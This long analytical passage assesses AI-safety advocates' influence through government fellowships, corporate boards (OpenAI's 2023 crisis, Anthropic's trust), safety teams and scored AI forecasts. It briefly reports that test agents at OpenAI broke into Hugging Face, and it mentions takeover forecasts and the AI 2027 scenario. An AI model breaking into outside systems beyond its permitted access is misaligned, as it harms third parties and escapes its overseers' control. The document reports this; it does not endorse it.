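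The British centre also had much more money. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies roughly $80 million for a country with far fewer leading AI companies. Between 2022 and 2024, donors gave Horizon alone about as much per year to send specialists into Washington as the American government allots to its own testing centre.

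The British institute has $80 million a year, so it can hire researchers who would otherwise work for AI companies and keep studying a subject after ministers have moved on. Secure funding and cross-party support improved its capacity and made its access more reliable, but did not give it formal authority to force a company to hand over a model. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but went more than a year in office without introducing a bill.

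The institute also cannot count on keeping its staff. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, now leads Resolution, a research organisation to which Coefficient Giving committed $160 million. That is about two years of the British institute's budget, or sixteen years of its American counterpart's. Philanthropic money can staff a government through fellowships, but it can also draw away the government's best researchers, and a funder that counts only its fellows would miss that second effect.

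### What a career record can prove

A list of the government posts specialists have held is good evidence of access but much weaker evidence of influence, mainly because offices take specialists whose subject already interests them. A committee that requests an AI fellow has probably already decided to do something about AI. If it holds a hearing six months later, the hearing might have happened without the fellow, although the fellow may have improved the questions.

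Staff also have good reasons to keep quiet about what they changed. A senator's aide who tells a reporter "I wrote that clause" embarrasses the senator and may not get another job in Congress. The public record therefore comes mostly from people with an interest in the story. Horizon writes flattering profiles of its alumni, and critics look for alumni near policies they dislike. Neither account would include a fellow who talked a senator out of a bad amendment.

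Horizon could run a fairer test with records it may already have. Some offices have presumably interviewed a fellow who then chose another host for reasons unrelated to policy, such as preferring the Senate to the House. Horizon could compare what these offices later did on AI with what the host offices did. This would remove much of the bias, because both groups had wanted a fellow. The Examiner counted only 15 congressional fellows, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect, but it might still be worth doing as the numbers grow. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has assessed Horizon without such a comparison.

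Appointments can also end before they have any effect. Fall served for three months, hardly long enough to hire a team, and Burns never started. If a specialist stays but a superior leaves, the job can lose most of its value, much as lobbyists lost income when the senator they had worked for left office. A funder that counts placements should ask how long people stayed and whether their superiors stayed too.

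The safety institute's testing work continued under two presidents while its directors changed, which suggests that teams last longer than leaders. Finding a security flaw in an AI agent takes the same skills whoever is president. A donor or government that wants lasting influence might do better to build a team of twenty testers than to get one ally appointed as director, although whoever is in charge would still decide what the team tests and whether anyone may read the results.

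### Expertise for any administration, or donors' staff in public office

Supporters of placement think government needs people who understand AI whichever party is in power. Zwetsloot argues that companies cannot be left to govern the technology alone, and that government struggles to help govern it because it lacks talent and independent expertise. An office without its own specialist still has to make decisions, and AI companies' lobbyists will offer to explain the subject. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) also calls for rebuilding expertise inside government. On this view, it matters little whether a fellow fears AI, because a Republican who wants to compete with China and a Democrat who wants safety tests both need someone who can tell whether a proposed rule would work. Elected members also remain free to reject the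 advice.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the arrangement is a conflict of interest because fellows may help write rules on matters in which their funders have a stake. He said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. That description is loose, since the nonprofit's largest known funder is a foundation, although some early fellows did come straight from large AI companies. His objection doesn't depend on fellows being dishonest. Voters can't remove the donor who paid for a senator's adviser, as they can the senator, and they may not know the donor's identity when the money comes through a donor-advised fund. The charge of hidden influence became part of the wider campaign against effective altruism in 2026.

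Horizon's promise to refuse donors who want specific outcomes only partly answers this. It has to judge donors' motives, and a donor who expects informed officials to favour AI safety can support the programme without asking for anything. Recusal, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, would not work well because Coefficient pays for work on so much of AI policy that a fellow who avoided all of it would have little left to do. It would be more practical for Horizon to publish the original source of each large gift and for host offices to disclose which of their staff Horizon pays.

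How serious the problem is depends largely on who would otherwise do the work. A fellow probably makes the office less dependent on outside interests if the alternative is a company lobbyist, but if the office could have had a publicly paid specialist instead, donor funding introduces a conflict that the public could have avoided for about $150,000 a year. Zwetsloot himself told the Chronicle that fellowships are no long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house capacity. Congress used to have some in the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised both parties on science and technology for about two decades, until a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995.

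## Company records: AI safety advocates on boards and staffs

Unlike a government fellow, who can only advise, a company director can vote to replace the chief executive. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, obtained a seat on the board of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took the seat.

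### What the 2017 grant bought

Open Philanthropy cared more about a seat on OpenAI's board than about the research its money would fund. According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the main benefits would come from a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this partnership. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

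Open Philanthropy made the grant because it thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only worked on the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might bring.

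OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies, but Karnofsky's effect on it is much harder to establish. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI named the remaining directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. Karnofsky therefore had one of four votes, and founders held the other three. By one account he kept pressing the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but nobody has publicly identified a decision that went differently because of him. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but outsiders can't answer that without knowing what happened in board meetings.

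The grant may also have helped OpenAI in ways the funder did not intend. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a major safety funder. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A researcher choosing an employer could reasonably take a grant of that size as a sign that OpenAI was a responsible place to build AI. The effect on safety depends on whether such recruits made OpenAI more careful or mostly sped up its work.

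Personal ties make it harder to isolate the effect of Karnofsky's board seat. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Even without the seat, Karnofsky might have heard a good deal about OpenAI and had some influence on its researchers.

He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to set up CSET, joined the board later that year. Open Philanthropy therefore had no seat of its own when the board faced its crisis, though Toner was still a director.

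### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI had added a commercial arm by then, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. Altman's dismissal as chief executive began with complaints from OpenAI's managers. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave him screenshots and other material, which he turned into a 52-page memo for the three independent directors: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

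Much of what the public knows comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, the Daily Journal reports. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them, according to the Piedmont Exedra. In a memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected these descriptions in court and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

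On November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the change the next day in a blog post, which said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Altman testified that he had warned them announcing it this way would cause chaos, according to Lopatto (2026).

The directors lost control over the weekend. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, sided with Altman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. Murati did not tell the staff that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. By Monday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 750 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft in a letter that Murati was the first to sign,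 according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement", according to Sutskever's deposition as reported in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

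### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but to reverse the decision, their opponents only had to make the company unworkable without him. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made their threat to leave credible, because 750 people could continue the same work together elsewhere. If each of them had needed to find a new job, the directors might have been able to wait.

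Some who signed the letter were not loyal to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care less about safety, according to a report on Sarkari Forms. The directors could have expected people like Campbell to support closer oversight of Altman, but the threat of collapse led them to side against the directors.

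Murati's support might have changed the result. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner was a director on the losing side, and Murati may have had good reasons for caution. She had told the board that she would not serve as interim chief unless it could make its decision look legitimate. But the directors made a serious mistake by acting before they knew whether their chosen successor would defend the decision in public.

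The directors never made a convincing public case either. Their first statement gave no examples. Toner explained in December that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, but Altman had returned by then. Fortune (2023) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla had already blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'".

More detail would have helped with some employees, but the evidence had weaknesses. Sutskever admitted under oath that he had relied on Murati for several allegations without checking them with the people concerned. He also thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He testified that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, since OpenAI's stated mission was to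 benefit humanity, but it was a very bad way to win over people whose jobs were at stake.

An independent review blamed the crisis on a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, though people often describe it as a fight between safety and profit. Murati called her complaints "completely management related". But she also told Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks), which is some evidence that safety was a concern. The two explanations also overlap, because a board can't judge whether a product is safe if it doesn't hear about the launch.

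The crisis is stronger evidence about board power than any charter, because it shows what happened when the directors used their authority against determined opposition. But it is one case, and it involved a small board and a rich partner ready to hire the whole staff. It does not show how employees would react if directors blocked a model and published evidence that the model was dangerous.

### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

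OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Such a company must balance its owners' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the new corporation. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

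The agreement also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Halting a release is a smaller power than dismissing the chief executive, but it may be easier to use, because employees who would leave to follow a popular boss are less likely to leave over a two-month product delay.

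The committee still has to find out about a problem in time. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he should see more than a director who relies on summaries.

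Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation itself also has this conflict, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and a halt that lowered their price would leave it less to give away.

A power to halt releases also can't prevent accidents that happen before release. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and a decision about public release would have come too late to stop them. The committee could have demanded stricter testing procedures beforehand, but only if somebody had recognised the danger. Aprill also points out that companies have to publish very little about how they govern themselves, so the public may never hear whether the committee delayed a model or decided not to.

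### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose most of its directors. In 2023 the Trust could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise that number to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

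Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out who can vote on what. The table adds details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

| Group | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | No vote on general shareholder matters |
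| Seven co-founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days |
| Employees, excluding the founders | Decide a dispute over one of the Trust's four directors | Only if the board's nominating committee rejects the Trust's choice |
| Public shareholders | Cast up to 49.9% of the votes on other matters | Cannot outvote the founders if most of them agree |

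The employees' vote could decide who has a majority on Anthropic's board. The Trust can choose three directors without challenge, and the founders can choose three. For the seventh seat, the nominating committee can reject the Trust's candidate and ask the staff to decide. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026) probably has this arrangement in mind when he concludes, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff overruled their board with a letter and a threat to leave.

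*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is private, but loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

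The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. The first group included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Both had worked on AI risk for years, and both had left by the spring of 2024. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They may be very good at spotting a dishonest executive, but they would need advice to judge whether a model could deceive its testers. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

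It is also unclear whether a decision about a dangerous release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on such a decision. The board does have a safety and risk committee, and the Trust chose both of the directors currently on it. No public conflict has tested these arrangements. If most of the staff supported the founders, the Trust's directors would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

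### What safety teams got, and what they lost

Employees usually have less formal power than directors, but they see problems sooner. In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to give its new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

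OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If its computing power hypothetically tripled every year, it would have 81 times as much after four years, and the promised amount would be about 0.25 percent of the total. That could still support a great deal of research.

By Leike's account, the team did not get even that. Fortune (2024) reports that he resigned in May 2024, saying it had become clear that management had no intention of giving his team the promised resources. Sutskever left the same month. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. Leike could direct his researchers, but other people controlled the computers, and his only leverage to enforce the promise was to leave.

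Campbell's team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, lasted a little longer. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve the team. She testified that about half its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there. Some of the work may have continued under other names, but Campbell saw no role in which she could continue hers.

OpenAI adopted some safety practices, though it may not have followed them reliably. By 2023 it had a board that reviewed models before release. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Sutskever, whose memo had covered the same episode, testified that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed.

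The most widely adopted idea from safety staff is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others developed at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Its inventors saw it as a step towards AI that follows human intentions. It also made chatbots much more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Its adoption is clear evidence that safety researchers can change how companies build AI. But companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, and it probably sped up the race that many safety researchers wanted to slow.

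As with government fellows, most small successes are missing from the public record. Resignations make the news, but when an engineer persuades a colleague to fix a dangerous setting before launch, the public usually doesn't find out. Confidentiality agreements may prevent either of them from mentioning it.

### The dispute over working inside

People who defend taking these jobs think employees shape hundreds of daily decisions that regulators never see. A safety researcher can choose what to test and argue with the people who run the training. Some insiders add that companies care more about time than equipment. A company racing its rivals will fight a safety review that delays a release by a month, but may give up 5 percent of its computing power with little complaint. For a company with a million AI chips (another invented number), that would be 50,000 chips, far more than a typical nonprofit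 could afford. On this view, safety staff can do a lot of valuable research by asking for things that do not delay a release.

Critics reply that the company grants these requests because they do not affect its plans. They expect it to put competition ahead of any safety policy or team when the two seriously conflict, and the Superalignment promise is their best example. They add that safety staff make the company look responsible to recruits and legislators, much as Hoffman thought the 2017 grant did. Defenders answer that research that works is worth giving the company some good publicity. They also note that breaking the promise hurt OpenAI's reputation, so the promise makes little sense as a public relations plan.

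Both sides expect companies to grant safety staff measures that barely affect the business and to resist those that would seriously set it back. They disagree mainly about whether the minor measures are enough. People inside could prevent a catastrophe if the worst danger is a flaw that a well-equipped team could find and fix without delaying a release. But if safety requires a company to stop for a year while its rivals continue, a research team is very unlikely to achieve it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any limits on its pace to apply across the industry. Companies do sometimes put significant business at risk, as Anthropic did with its Pentagon work in early 2026 in a dispute over how the military could use its models. But the company's leaders made that decision, and it doesn't show that safety staff could have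 forced it.

The value of an insider also depends on who would otherwise have the job. If the alternative is someone who doesn't care about safety, even a modest influence on daily decisions is a gain. If the company would otherwise struggle to find talented people, joining may mostly help it move faster. The argument that the alternative would be worse is hard to limit, since nearly every company has a rival that looks more reckless. Campbell signed a letter for Altman's return for this reason, and a year later OpenAI dissolved her team. Someone who takes such a job could decide before starting which broken promise would make them leave.

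## Scored forecasts: who has predicted AI progress accurately

Safety staff and advocates often ask officials to act on a danger that hasn't appeared yet. Although officials can't check such a warning directly, they can look at how well the person giving it has predicted other things. Since 2021 several groups have made dated, numerical forecasts about AI, and enough results are now known to compare their accuracy.

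### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions.

A good average Brier score requires both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. Resolution is the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 90 percent for fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10 percent for the other fifty, of which 5 happen. The second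 is just as well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09.

In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters, generalists who ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments, had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6 percent. Their scores were (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

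One question isn't enough to rank the two groups. Suppose the real chance, given what anyone could have known in 2022, was 5 percent. The superforecasters would then have been slightly closer to the truth, with an expected score almost identical to the experts' (0.048 versus 0.049), and the experts would have come out ahead only because something unlikely happened. A person who says 100 percent to everything would have got a perfect score on this question. The result is still modest evidence in the experts' favor, because they gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

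### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent June to October 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers also wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. By the time of the institute's review, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

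Four of those concerned AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

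If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both groups would have done better by forecasting 50 percent every time. All four results depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the gap between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks.

The superforecasters' caution helped them on questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not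 beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

The tournament could not show whose forecasts of long-term risk deserve more trust. On average, the experts gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the superforecasters gave 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' estimates of long-term risks and their accuracy in predicting the next three years.

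Other contests confirm that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in particular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a series of contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. The best calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

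### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its long-range questions are still open, but the early results match the tournament's pattern.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks AI can handle by how long they take a human expert. In the survey wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. AI could then complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so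 most of the growth the experts had expected by December had already happened.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that the panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September.

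Mathematics produced the largest misses. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or help to, by 2040. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2027 was 7 percent. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. If that solution counts, the 60 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable only because the score doesn't reflect that the solution came 14 years before the deadline. Asking for probabilities by 2027, 2030 and 2035 as well would have exposed the error.

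Panellists' forecasts are moving in the direction that would correct their past errors. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, nearly matching the experts' estimate. But neither group expects artificial general intelligence soon. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that AI beats a strong professional at nearly all work done without physical labour, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047.

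### A survey of people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in 2025. It found most of them through its newsletter and the social network X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
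|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

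The first two forecasts are impressive, especially as FrontierMath scores had just jumped from 2 to 24 percent with one new OpenAI model. On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was a few months old, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given $19.2 billion at most even from the right starting point.

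Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance of a rise for hacking, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and the outcomes depended on a company's judgement of its own products. But these were the questions closest to actual harm, and respondents did not repeat their strong performance on FrontierMath.

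People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion, because nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040.

### AI 2027 and its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small research group called the AI Futures Project, owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. OpenAI hired him a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said a reader who didn't notice the post's date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, had by then worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, so he was not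 a neutral judge. The 2021 post expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

The bigger difficulty is that people noticed Kokotajlo's post because its predictions turned out well. If 1,000 people answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about four would get every answer right and seem like skilled forecasters. The post was far more detailed than eight coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. But nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that went wrong and were forgotten. A fairer test is to score the predictions a forecaster makes once people are already watching.

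Kokotajlo took that test in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median was somewhat later. The two can differ a lot when there is a long tail of later possibilities, and many readers missed the distinction.

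In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at roughly 65 percent of the expected pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July. At that pace, progress the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16. They graded their own predictions, but they didn't use the most flattering method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent or more in February.

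| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18B | About $20B |
| First $500B valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025, for OpenAI |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38B | About $65B (Anthropic) |

The last row comes from Todd, who ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its descriptions of 2025 held up well. In the scenario, AI assistants that order food or book trips struggle to find users, while coding agents change programmers' work. On the most important variable, how much AI speeds up AI research, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that actual progress was behind the scenario. They also admit that a graph published with the scenario misrepresented what their model implied about coding time horizons. Actual progress almost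 exactly matched the model's pace, but was only two-thirds as fast as the line on the graph.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Eli Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, partly because of corrections to the group's model. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

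Less than three months later, they changed their minds drastically. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

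If METR's estimate is right, a forecast below 4 percent scores at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad. The comparison is a little harsh because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Forecasters should also change their minds when they learn something surprising. But the new dates can't be scored until 2027 and 2028, and the authors' record up to August is a reason to expect more surprises in either direction.

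Others also shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of these changes followed the same METR report, so they are not independent confirmation of it.

### Sceptics and company leaders

Some sceptics have also done badly on this kind of test. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, according to Todd. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy". But forecasters who expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now were right, as were those who expected few Americans to see AI as the country's main problem.

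The most serious recent challenge to AI 2027 concerns the difference between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with new data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes inside those companies. An extrapolation of METR's measure implies that the best AI could complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80 percent success in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 and 9 minutes. If those figures are the right comparison, AI 2027 greatly overestimated the ability its argument most depends on, though it underestimated revenue. Critics have replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Naam is evaluating other people's forecasts after the fact, so the essay doesn't give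 him a forecasting record of his own.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings at first but objects to the conclusions people have drawn from them. METR studied the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next stage, in which automated researchers produce AI that beats experts in every field, because that may require data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli thinks METR's report has no bearing on that doubt. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

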